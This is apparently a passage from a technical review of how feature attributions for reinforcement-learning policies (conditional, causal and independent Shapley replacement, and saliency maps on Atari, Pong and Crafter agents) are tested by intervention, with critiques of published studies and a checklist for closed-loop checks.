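In their road-sign example, a vehicle visits two junctions. At one, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and at the other it points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle follows the arrow both times. Since the distance also identifies the junction, conditional replacement gives direction and distance 0.25 each for the right turn, and would do so even for a network that reads only the arrow. Independent replacement would give such a network 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, but it would also feed the network signs that never occur, such as a right arrow with 2 miles.

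Conditional scores have the advantage of depending only on what the policy does in visited states, so two networks that act identically there get identical scores even if their slopes differ. For example, duplicated pressure inputs get equal credit whether their slopes are 0.5 and 0.5 or 3 and −2. The disadvantage is that the scores can't show that the network with slopes of 3 and −2 would react strongly if the two readings disagreed. Conditional replacement also still splits the credit for pressure, with each copy getting only half.

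### Credit for unrelated features

Conditional replacement can even give credit to an unused feature that is unrelated to the one the policy uses. Martin and Haufe demonstrate this with a prediction problem instead of a policy. They simulate blood glucose as

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate at breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes in this simulation. Yet when they predict diabetes from glucose and breakfast, large breakfasts get negative Shapley values, as if they protected against the disease. The reason is that a large breakfast can explain a high glucose reading, which makes diabetes less likely given that reading. Statisticians call this collider bias, because arrows from two causes meet at the same variable.

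The same thing can happen with a policy. Suppose a drone's ground speed equals its airspeed minus the headwind, and airspeed and headwind vary independently with the same spread. The policy receives all three but uses only airspeed, $a = u$. When airspeed and headwind are both 1 unit above average, ground speed is average, and conditional replacement gives airspeed a score of 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. Headwind gets credit because airspeed can be calculated from headwind and ground speed. With independent replacement, airspeed gets a score of 1 and the others get 0.

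Martin and Haufe propose setting the other known features by intervention instead of conditioning on their observed values. In their example, breakfast then gets no credit. Their method, like that of Wang and colleagues, requires the causal graph.

### Conditional and causal scores in practice

Conditional replacement is hard to compute. With continuous features, no two visited states match exactly, so the analyst needs a model of how the missing features depend on the known ones. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* reduces the work by training a network to predict the Shapley values directly. The network can learn from noisy single-sample estimates, without a separate model for the missing features.

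Software often replaces features independently even when the theory calls for conditional replacement. Beechey and colleagues (2023) observed that earlier researchers had applied the SHAP package directly to policies, and that all the package's approximations assumed independent features. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) use the conditional formula because masking features can create states unlike those the policy has met. They recorded 1,000 episodes per game, reduced each Atari screen to 16 numbers and computed SHAP scores for those numbers. They don't name a method for estimating the conditional distribution in the main text, so it is unclear whether the scores are conditional.

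One of their results shows a limit of conditional scores. In MsPacman, a policy trained with A2C took the same action in every recorded state, and every feature scored close to zero. These scores correctly describe the policy's behaviour in those states, since knowing a feature would not help predict the action. But the network's log-probabilities could still have large gradients, and these might show which inputs come closest to changing the action.

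A third kind of replacement estimates total effects by setting the known features through an intervention in the world, which changes the features they cause but not the features that cause them. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduced this version and showed how to split each score into a direct and an indirect part. It uses the same notation for an intervention as Janzing and colleagues, but they intervene on the network's inputs instead of the world.

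*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared causal and independent replacement on a real robot arm. The policy had eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. While the arm pushed the lever, independent replacement gave more credit to the two distances, and causal replacement gave more to the joint angles. Both methods gave little credit to the gripper opening for the joint movements.

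The researchers consider the causal scores closer to human intuition, since the joints determine where the gripper is. But they explain that the joints got more credit because they had specified in advance that joint angles come before distances in the causal order. The result is therefore not evidence that this order is right. The software also required them to include causal links they doubted, such as an effect of the joint angles on the gripper opening.

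### Gradients of a learned environment model

*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) shows how badly gradients can do when inputs move together, though it uses a different derivative from a saliency ranking. The researchers wanted to find which of an agent's inputs its actions can influence. They took simulated control tasks and added inputs that the actions could not affect. Many of these distractors imitated the scale, variance and timing of real inputs.

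The gradient baseline trained a network $f$ to predict the next state from the current state and action. It scored each input $i$ by the average size of $\partial f_i/\partial a$, kept as many of the top-scoring inputs as there were real ones, and trained a new policy on those. In tasks with 50 distractors, 44% to 50% of the selected inputs were real (an F1 score of 0.44 to 0.50), and the policies trained on them performed poorly.

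| Task | All inputs | Selected by gradient | Selected by intervention | Real inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 725 | 56 | 834 | 821 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 365 | 62 | 587 | 775 |
| Hop on one leg | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Reach a small target | 12 | 5 | 929 | 925 |

The numbers are average returns over five training runs. The fourth column shows the researchers' own method, Interventional Boundary Discovery. It compares runs under a simple test policy with runs in which every action is random, and keeps the inputs that move differently in the two. Its F1 score averaged 0.95 over twelve settings.

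Liu and colleagues attribute the gradient baseline's failure to distractors that move together with real inputs, but another of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They added a hidden variable that could influence both the actions and 12 extra distractors. The baseline's F1 score was only 0.56 when the variable influenced neither, and it fell to 0.46 when the variable influenced both. The score of a selector based on statistical dependence between inputs and actions fell much further, from 0.92 to 0.40. Much of the gradient baseline's error must therefore have another source, perhaps a poorly fitted model.

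These results are only an analogy for policy saliency, not a test of it. The baseline differentiates a learned model of the environment with respect to the actions, while a saliency ranking differentiates the policy with respect to its inputs. The model's gradient is an estimate of how the environment works and can be wrong, whereas the policy's gradient is an exact property of the network under study.

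The experiment is more relevant to total effects, because Wang and colleagues also fit their functions to recorded runs. If two features move together because of a hidden cause, a function fitted this way can make one look like a cause of the other. Liu and colleagues avoided this mistake for actions by randomising them. To check whether one feature affects another, an analyst would similarly have to change the first in the environment and see whether the second responds.

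## What happened when claims about Atari agents were tested

Researchers who explain game-playing agents with saliency maps have rarely made such changes to check their explanations. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map and found 11 that used the maps to make claims about an agent's behaviour. Those papers made 46 claims, only 3 of which had any further experimental support.

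| | Jacobian maps | Perturbation maps | Attention maps | Object maps | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about what the agent focuses on | 21 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 46 |
| Of these, claims that explain behaviour | 19 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| Claims with further evidence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Object maps show the effect of covering a whole object with the background colour. Attention maps show the weights that some networks compute to select parts of the image. Almost half of the claims were based on Jacobian maps, which use the plain gradient, but none of the tests used these maps.

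In two of the three tests, the researchers altered the screen. They suspected that a Ms Pacman agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside a path it had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. They also inverted the triangle of enemy ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third test, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, and when they watched more games they found that it mostly died of suffocation. The survey shows that almost nobody had tested claims based on saliency, but since all three suspicions were right, it isn't evidence that such claims are usually false.

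Some of the claims could not be checked. One paper stated that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and another that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" as it nears its target. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent misunderstood something. Saliency maps have remained popular since then. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works that use them and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for an analysis of the practice.

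### Stating a claim so that it can fail

Atrey and colleagues propose a template for such claims:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\}, \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}.$$

A well-known claim about Breakout is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it. In the template, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ is the ability to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle to send the ball towards that tunnel. This form of the claim implies, for example, that an agent that recognises tunnels should also respond to a tunnel in another part of the wall.

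An experimenter has to change something to test a prediction, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. The game state in the table is the game's own record of the score and where everything is.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
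| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causal models, where it describes an intervention that changes more than the one thing it was meant to change. Whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the concept under study. For instance, moving the player changes its distance from an enemy but not the displayed score.

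Blurring or masking part of the screen doesn't change the game state, so it usually produces a distorted image. Atrey and colleagues therefore consider semantics-preserving interventions a better test of claims about tunnels or enemies. These interventions require control over the game itself, but the source code of the original Atari games is not public. The team instead used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which the experimenter can set the position of every object. According to *Toybox* (2019), such experiments can separate competing explanations of an agent's behaviour and give much more specific information than saliency maps.

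Atrey and colleagues ran three case studies on agents for Breakout and Amidar. They trained the agents for 40 million steps with A2C, using default settings, and computed Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency in the same altered states.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The first study began with a frame in which the tunnel was highly salient. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways by varying distances, which moved the tunnel but kept its shape. The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right.

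The paddle was on the right, so the agent might have responded more to tunnels near the paddle. The researchers therefore moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, but the original saliency pattern did not return. It also disappeared when they reflected the bricks alone, or the bricks, ball and paddle together. They concluded that saliency depended heavily on location, so a rise in saliency when a tunnel forms does not show that the tunnel caused the rise.

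### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player has to walk along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or it might use the score to look up its place in a memorised route, which could work because the game is deterministic. They altered the displayed score in four ways:

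- Reset: the score returns to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- Random: the score changes to a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- Fixed: the score stays at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- Decreasing: the score starts at 3,000 and falls by between 1 and 20 at every time step.

The results are averages over 50 samples of the first 1,000 time steps. All four changes affected the agent's reward to different degrees, usually by making the agent die earlier. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its level in the unaltered game. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

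| Change to the score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Jacobian saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Decreasing | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even at the largest of these correlations, 0.286, one quantity accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the other. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine how well the agent will play.

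The paper is inconsistent about whether the correlations are statistically significant. The main text calls the object-saliency correlations insignificant for all but one of the four changes, but the appendix gives very small p-values for three of them and a large one only for the fixed score. The p-values seem to come from a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent. Successive steps are nearly identical, so the p-values are far too small and the inconsistency matters little. The analysis could also have created some of the correlation. When an agent died, Atrey and colleagues froze its reward and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps, so an early death lowered both.

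### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The third study tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, which would suggest that the agent has learned to watch for nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of normal play and compared each enemy's object saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured the saliency again.

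For object saliency, the correlations in normal play ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across the five enemies. A negative correlation means that closer enemies were more salient. The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because its reported p-value of 0.35 fits the weaker correlation. Another enemy's correlation of −0.275 is consistent with its p-value. After the interventions, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

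Atrey and colleagues report that the other two methods gave the same result, but their appendix is less clear. In normal play, perturbation saliency was higher for closer enemies in all five cases, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When they moved the enemies, the correlation was −0.126 for the enemy with the most data and not significant for the others. For Jacobian saliency, the appendix lists a slope, a correlation and a p-value of exactly 0 for every enemy they moved. A correlation of 0 can't have a p-value of 0, so these entries probably reflect a failed calculation or a saliency that never changed. The study is reasonable evidence that distance has little effect on object saliency, but it doesn't establish whether distance affects gradient saliency.

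### How much the case studies prove

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. The Amidar score is weaker support for this than it first appears. The maps marked the score as important, and changing it harmed the agent's play, so they had correctly identified an input the agent used. But they failed to indicate how much harm each change would cause.

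We shouldn't expect saliency to vary with harm, because an input with a constant influence has the same saliency however much harm it causes. The room heater from the beginning has a slope of −0.5 for indoor temperature whatever the thermometer reads. If the thermometer reads 1 degree too low, the heater draws 0.5 kW too much. If it reads 10 degrees too low, the heater draws 5 kW too much, an error ten times as large with the same saliency.

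The harm also does not show how the agent used the score. An agent that looked up its moves by score would play worse, but so might one whose network reacted badly to an unfamiliar number, such as 3,000 at the start of a game. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing the agent a score from a later point in its usual route and checking whether it made the moves that belong to that point.

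A different weakness of the Breakout study is its assumption that tunnels will have similar saliency wherever they are if the agent understands them. Saliency depends on the state even when the rule behind the action stays the same. The braking controller described earlier applies the same rule at gaps of 50 m and 70 m, yet its slope is very large at 50 m and almost zero at 70 m. Likewise, an agent might aim at any tunnel but be sensitive to its exact position only when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

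The study rules out the simplest account, that a tunnel's presence is enough to produce the saliency. It doesn't show that the agent failed to aim at the tunnels it normally digs, because Atrey and colleagues measured how the saliency changed when the tunnel moved, but not where the agent then sent the ball. They also didn't measure whether the agent avoided nearby enemies in the enemy study. They measured the behaviour that the template puts at the end of each claim only in the score study.

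These cases are also hard to generalise from. Atrey and colleagues tested one training method on two games, and they chose hypotheses about behaviour that looked atypical, interesting or popular. They present the work mainly as a method for testing explanations and call their choice of model arbitrary. That choice can matter a great deal, since the agents that Beylier and colleagues trained with Q-learning and with A2C reacted very differently to recoloured bricks.

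Part of the criticism does not apply to policies with named inputs, because nobody has to guess what a pressure reading stands for. But it is just as uncertain to infer what the policy has learned from a salient input, and then to infer what the policy does from what it has learned. The air traffic agent studied by Mehmeti and colleagues had named inputs, but when they interpreted its gradients as a shift in priority from safety to reaching its goal, they still made the kind of claim that Atrey and colleagues criticise.

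### What people infer from saliency maps

A map can identify the right inputs and still mislead the person looking at it. Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their perturbation maps could help people recognise an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. They trained agents to copy an expert agent and added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the expert's move. The hint pixels had random values for the control agents. All the agents scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

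They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent trained with real hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Without saliency maps, 21 of the 31 students thought the agent trained with real hints relied mainly on the ball. With maps, 21 named the hint pixels.

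This result is encouraging, but the task was easy. The hint pixels obviously didn't belong in the game, so a student who saw them highlighted had little left to interpret. Even so, 13 of the 31 students did not choose the control agent. Every student also saw the videos without saliency maps first, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the agents a second time.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, ran a larger and better controlled study with 133 people recruited online. They trained one Pacman agent on the normal game reward, one on a reward only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants watched short scenes of each agent, chose the objects that mattered most to its strategy, and judged which of two agents played better.

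The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Two groups saw randomly chosen scenes, and the other two saw scenes where the choice of action made a large difference to the agent's predicted return. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps made with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Scenes | Saliency maps | Mean score for choosing objects | Correct comparisons of agents |
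|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

People were clearly better at choosing the right objects when they were shown important scenes. Adding saliency maps produced no significant improvement in either task. The result closest to significance was the rise from 54% to 65% in the comparisons, with a p-value of 0.062. With random scenes, the maps seem to have made people worse at choosing objects. The tests were evidently one-sided, checking only for improvement. Testing for a decline would give a p-value of about 0.035, but with this many tests, one such result could easily be chance.

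The maps may have helped people with one task, describing the agents' strategies. Among people who saw important scenes, those with maps scored 2.13 on average for their descriptions, compared with 1.50 for those without (p = 0.088). More of those with maps noticed that the agents attended mostly to the area around Pacman.

Participants' comments and written answers suggest why the maps had so little effect. When people in the groups with maps described an agent's strategy, fewer than a third of their explanations mentioned the maps, and some people found the highlighting hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent with widely spread saliency was good because it considered more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. Among the 19 participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those with maps compared the agents more accurately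 than those without. Each group had about four of these participants, so this result is only a reason for further study.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The students had to notice one strange object, whereas the Pacman participants had to work out a strategy from ordinary objects that every agent uses to some extent. The chess players in the study by Puri and colleagues solved more puzzles with good maps, but they also had an easier task than the Pacman participants, because they could study a still position and were looking for a single good move.

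People's opinions of a map are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues showed 63 people nine game situations with maps from their own method, VisionMask. More than 89% found the maps helpful for understanding the agent's decisions, but the researchers did not test whether they understood the agent any better.

The same paper also contains more informative evidence. In a scene from Super Mario Bros, the map highlighted a piranha plant, and removing the plant changed the agent's action from moving left to jumping right. Zuo and colleagues also tested many scenes by keeping the highlighted parts and replacing the rest with background. With maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, the agent chose the same action as before in 17% of cases in Super Mario Bros and 93% in a driving simulator. With VisionMask, the figures were 96%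 and 98%. But Zuo and colleagues had trained VisionMask to pick out regions that preserve the agent's choice, so it had an advantage in this test.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a now well-known shortcut in Pong by inspecting a different kind of policy. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they built agents that first convert the screen into named objects and relations, such as the vertical distance between two paddles. A decision tree then chooses the action, so a person can follow every step. Their Pong agent based a move on the position of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

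In Pong, the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. Their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated, so the paddle indicates where the ball is. The paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on screen.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The scores of both their own agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. They also built a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. When they retrained their agents without the opponent as an input, the new agents could play both the original game and the version with an invisible opponent.

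Saliency maps for the deep agents had not revealed the problem. They marked the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, but could not show that the agent used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. The maps looked sensible because a good player would watch the ball and might watch the opponent to aim away from it. As with the two thermometers, inputs that nearly always move together give a policy several ways to produce the same behaviour.

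The experiment with the invisible opponent shows that the deep agents need to see the opponent, but not that they ignore the ball. They might use both, or a missing paddle might disturb the network in some other way. Hiding the ball and leaving the opponent visible would test whether the agents ignore the ball.

Greydanus and colleagues had come close to identifying this problem six years earlier. In their maps of a Pong agent, almost nothing except the agent's own paddle was salient as the ball approached, "not even the ball". They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this particular opponent. They were probably right to suspect that the agent depended too much on its opponent, but they proposed a different mechanism from the one Delfosse and colleagues found, and they did not test it. Atrey and colleagues list their explanation among the claims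 without experimental support.

### Making the games easier

Delfosse's group later extended this approach to many other games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. HackAtari alters the original game's memory while it runs, whereas ToyBox rebuilds the games. Most variations are meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. One stops all the cars in Freeway, a game in which a chicken must cross a busy road. Another moves the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels, a change people often do not notice.

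Blüml and colleagues chose easier variations of the games because a lower score in a harder game is no surprise. To check that the variations were easier, they had about 130 people each play one of 15 games and then a variation of it. People's scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms Pacman. The deep agents' scores dropped sharply in most of the variations. Even IMPALA, the least affected deep agent, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received lists of objects instead of pixels were largely unaffected by colour changes, but they also did badly when the rules or movements changed.

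Blüml and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The results show that the agents' skills are narrow, but a shortcut is only one possible cause. An agent that has only seen moving cars may have learned a good rule for crossing between them but no rule for stationary cars. The comparison with human players is not quite fair either, because they already know what a stopped car means. They also played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, which may explain some of their improvement.

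The paper argues that saliency maps mislead people about why agents act, but its example is the Pong result of Delfosse and colleagues. It does not compare maps with the losses in the other games, so it doesn't show how often saliency would have given a warning. For some of these changes, a warning seems unlikely. For example, a map can mark the shields in Space Invaders as important, but it would not show that moving them by one pixel could disrupt the agent's play.

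### When saliency did predict behaviour

Beylier and colleagues designed their study partly in response to Atrey and colleagues, and it is the best evidence that saliency can predict what an agent will do. In Breakout, the agents with the most saliency on the bricks were the ones that failed when the bricks changed colour.

They also trained A2C agents on three versions of Pong. One had a single ball, one had a second ball that earned no reward, and one rewarded the agent for hitting the second ball with its paddle. Fifty agents trained with the unrewarded second ball had mostly higher saliency on the first ball, while fifty trained with the rewarded one had higher saliency on the second. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the colours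 of the balls did not change their preference.

The most useful result is that the ball that earned nothing still had some saliency and the agents still sometimes went for it, which no one would have expected from the rewards alone. It is less surprising that the agents preferred the more salient ball, because the reward determined which ball was worth hitting.

These results also show that the amount of saliency on an object corresponds only loosely to how much an agent's score falls when that object changes. In Breakout, the Q-learning agents had about three times as much of their saliency on the bricks as the agents trained with PPO and A2C. When the bricks changed colour, the PPO and A2C agents lost almost none of their score, whereas a loss proportional to saliency would have been about a third of the share that the Q-learning agents lost.

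## How to check a ranking by intervention

The most direct test of a ranking is to change the policy's inputs and record what the policy does. A full check has seven steps:

1. Write down the claim and the result it predicts.
2. Choose a set of visited states, a replacement for each feature and a realistic size for the change.
3. Replace one feature at a time and measure how far the action moves at that step.
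4. Keep each replacement in place while the policy runs, and measure the return.
5. Replace groups of features together.
6. Repeat the tests with random rankings, an input that cannot matter and networks with random weights.
7. Report every effect with an interval, including the effects that contradict the ranking.

### Writing the prediction first

The claim "pressure is important" is hard to disprove. For the compressor policy of Bezold and colleagues, a more testable claim would be that moving the pressure reading by 0.1 bar changes the setpoints, on average, at least twice as much as moving the first forecast value by its typical change over five seconds. Writing this down before the test stops the analyst from choosing the step size or the states after seeing which ones favour the ranking.

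The evidence also has to match the kind of claim. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) separate claims about association, about the effect of an intervention, and about what would have happened in a single case. In their example, a language model refuses harmful requests. If some internal activity predicts refusal, the two are associated. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the activity is the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect would carry over to new kinds of request.

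Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single cases hard to verify in language models. Such claims are easier to verify for one step of a policy with named inputs, because the analyst can change an input, rerun the network and see what the policy would have done. Finding out what would have happened over the next minute is harder and requires a simulator that can restart from that moment.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) wrote their predictions as an expected order of outputs. They used PPO to train an agent to play Crafter, a simple 2D game like Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 tasks. It has no memory, and the researchers suspected that it used its inventory to judge how many rewards were left.

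To test this, they took an early and a late state from each of 10,000 episodes, at 20% and 80% of the episode's length. They swapped the 12 inventory entries between the two states and left everything else unchanged. They expected the late inventory to lower the network's estimate of the return in both the early and the late scene. Both predictions held in 89.06% of the 10,000 pairs (95% interval 88.45% to 89.67%).

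This is far above chance, which would be 25% if the two changes were independent and each equally likely to go either way, and 50% if they always went in the same direction. But the count treats even a tiny fall in the estimate as a success, and swapping another group of inputs would have shown whether the effect is specific to the inventory. The test also measures the estimated return, not the action. To check a ranking of the policy's inputs, the analyst would make the same swap and record the action probabilities.

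*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes FAX, a system that automates the testing of claims. A language model drafts an explanation of a Crafter policy's decision, splits it into separate claims, and tests the doubtful ones by editing the state and running the policy. For example, if the draft attributes a decision to nearby iron, FAX can remove the iron. If the action stays the same, the test refutes the claim. When a test fails to run or gives an ambiguous result, FAX marks the claim as inconclusive and does not present it as fact.

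To score each explanation, another run of the language model used it to make five predictions about how the policy would act in edited states. With FAX, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative. When the language model reflected on its draft and rewrote it without running the policy, only 18% were correct. The improvement therefore came from the tests, although more than half of the predictions were still wrong.

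Kim and colleagues also found that some predictions are too easy. On three familiar datasets on diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model scored 74% without consulting the model it was explaining, compared with 70% for FAX. Similarly, any sensible compressor policy supplies more air when pressure falls, so we learn little about a particular network by confirming that it does this. The most useful predictions are about cases where two plausible policies would act differently.

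### Choosing the replacement

The analyst can replace a feature with a fixed value such as its average, its value from another visited state, or a random value that fits the other features, called a conditional draw. This choice can affect the result more than the feature's rank does. One example is the earlier controller, which computes $a = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ from two thermometers in the same tank.

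| Replacement for the first reading | Average change in the action |
|---|---|
| The average temperature | 8.0 |
| The reading from another visited state | 11.3 |
| A random reading that fits the second thermometer | 0.16 |

The two large numbers measure how the controller responds when the thermometers disagree, as they would in a sensor fault. The small one measures its response in normal operation, where the first thermometer adds almost nothing to the second. A fixed value or a swap therefore suits an analyst who wants to know which sensor failures are dangerous, while a conditional draw suits a claim about what drives the controller from day to day. With few inputs, an analyst can roughly approximate a conditional draw by finding visited states where the other features are close to their present values and taking the replacement value from one of them.

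Replacing an input with a fixed value has little effect in states where the input is already close to that value. For example, replacing a well-regulated pressure with its average changes hardly anything, however strongly the policy responds to pressure. Swapping in a reading from another state avoids this problem and produces changes of a realistic size, but it can combine readings that never occur together.

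A replacement can also introduce something new that may affect the network's output. Naderi and colleagues tested whether their agent's network had learned that collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected a diamond and removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. Of the four versions, the original state had the highest estimated return in 95.61% of cases, against 25% by chance. They replaced the diamond with stone, which they point out is not neutral because the agent can mine it too.

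Repeating the test with several replacements shows how much the result depends on the choice of replacement. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) ranked the inputs of a robot model using four replacements: average values, a plain grey image, blur and random noise. Rank correlations between the four rankings ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, and their top three features overlapped by 86% to 93%. The order was fairly stable, but the effect sizes varied more.

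### From one step to a whole run

For a continuous action, the one-step effect is the average absolute change in the action. For a policy that chooses from a list, the analyst can compare the probabilities before and after the change:

$$D(s,s') = \tfrac12 \sum_a \bigl|\pi(a\mid s) - \pi(a\mid s')\bigr| .$$

This is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the policy no longer takes any of the actions it took before. Counting how often the most probable action changes is also useful.

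In a closed-loop test, the policy receives the replacement at every step and lives with the consequences. If $J$ is the average return and $\pi^{(j)}$ is the policy with feature $j$ replaced, the loss is

$$L_j = J(\pi) - J(\pi^{(j)}).$$

Starting both versions from the same states, with the same random numbers, removes much of the noise from the comparison.

The effect of changing an input can shrink or grow over a run. In the compressor example, a pressure sensor that reads too low shifts the setpoints strongly at first, but the shift fades as the tank's true pressure rises. Malili found an effect that grew in simulated robot arms. The policies had learned from human demonstrations in which an object's reported position contained random errors, so they relied less on it. They could partly infer the object's position from the arm's own position, since people steer the arm towards the object.

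Malili measured one-step sensitivity as a finite-difference gain, computed from the 5 mm shifts described earlier. In this test the arm stays where the demonstrator put it, so its position still indicates the object's true location and weakens the effect of the false report. When the policy runs with a constant error of 10 mm, it steers the arm towards the wrong place, and the arm's position then seems to confirm the error. For all 15 policies that passed Malili's checks, sensitivity relative to a policy trained without errors was higher in closed loop than in the one-step test.

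Those checks are worth copying. Malili required each policy to be able to do the task, because a policy that ignores all its inputs also has low sensitivity. Malili left out states where the action was near its limit, but required at least a quarter of the states to remain. Malili also wrote each prediction and its pass mark in a timestamped file before collecting the data, and reported the predictions that failed. One of these was that all 15 policies would follow the false report fully, but only 8 did.

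One-step measurements can still help predict performance. For one task and one type of policy, Malili used earlier runs to relate one-step sensitivity to success. For new policies trained at two new noise levels, their sensitivities predicted success rates of 76.0% and 40.2%, and the measured rates were 75.8% and 37.5%. But the amount of training noise predicted success equally well, so low sensitivity may not have caused the failures.

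Kim and Park compared one-step and closed-loop rankings on 30 simulated tasks. Their robot model receives two camera views, the arm's state and a written instruction. They split each task into three to six phases according to changes in the robot's movement, and treated each input in each phase as a separate feature. They replaced features with average values, let the robot continue, and used Shapley values to divide credit for its success among the features.

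The first test of each ranking replaced its top one to five features and measured how much success fell. The second test kept only those features and replaced all the others. In both columns, a higher score means a better ranking.

| How features were ranked | Loss from replacing the top features | Success from keeping only the top features |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, Shapley values | 0.810 | 0.104 |
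| Closed loop, one feature at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the action at one step | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

On the first test, the one-step ranking achieved about three quarters of the best method's advantage over a random order. The test also favored the closed-loop rankings, because the researchers had built them using the same replacements and measure of success. Replacing one feature at a time did about as well as Shapley values on this test and takes far fewer runs. For 20 features, it needs 21 conditions, while the Shapley estimate needed 2,688 runs. Replacing one feature at a time did much worse at finding a small set of features that is enough for the task, although no method did well at that.

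The most important type of input changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. A single ranking over a whole run would not show this, so an analyst studying a policy that works in distinct phases should also rank the inputs separately for each phase.

### Controls

The simplest control is to replace a feature with its own value. If the effect is not exactly zero, the two runs differ in some other way, such as their random numbers. A second control is to include an input of pure noise during training. The policy's response to it shows how much sensitivity to an irrelevant input training can produce.

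Making the same replacements in networks with random weights shows whether the order of the inputs comes from the replacements themselves. If pressure has the largest effect in most random networks too, its replacement is probably just a larger change than the others. This control is useful only for effects measured at a single step, because a random network usually performs so badly that no replacement can lower its return much.

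The analyst should also compare the top features with random sets of the same size. Nine inputs give only 84 possible sets of three, so the analyst can test them all at one step and see where the ranking's top three fall among them.

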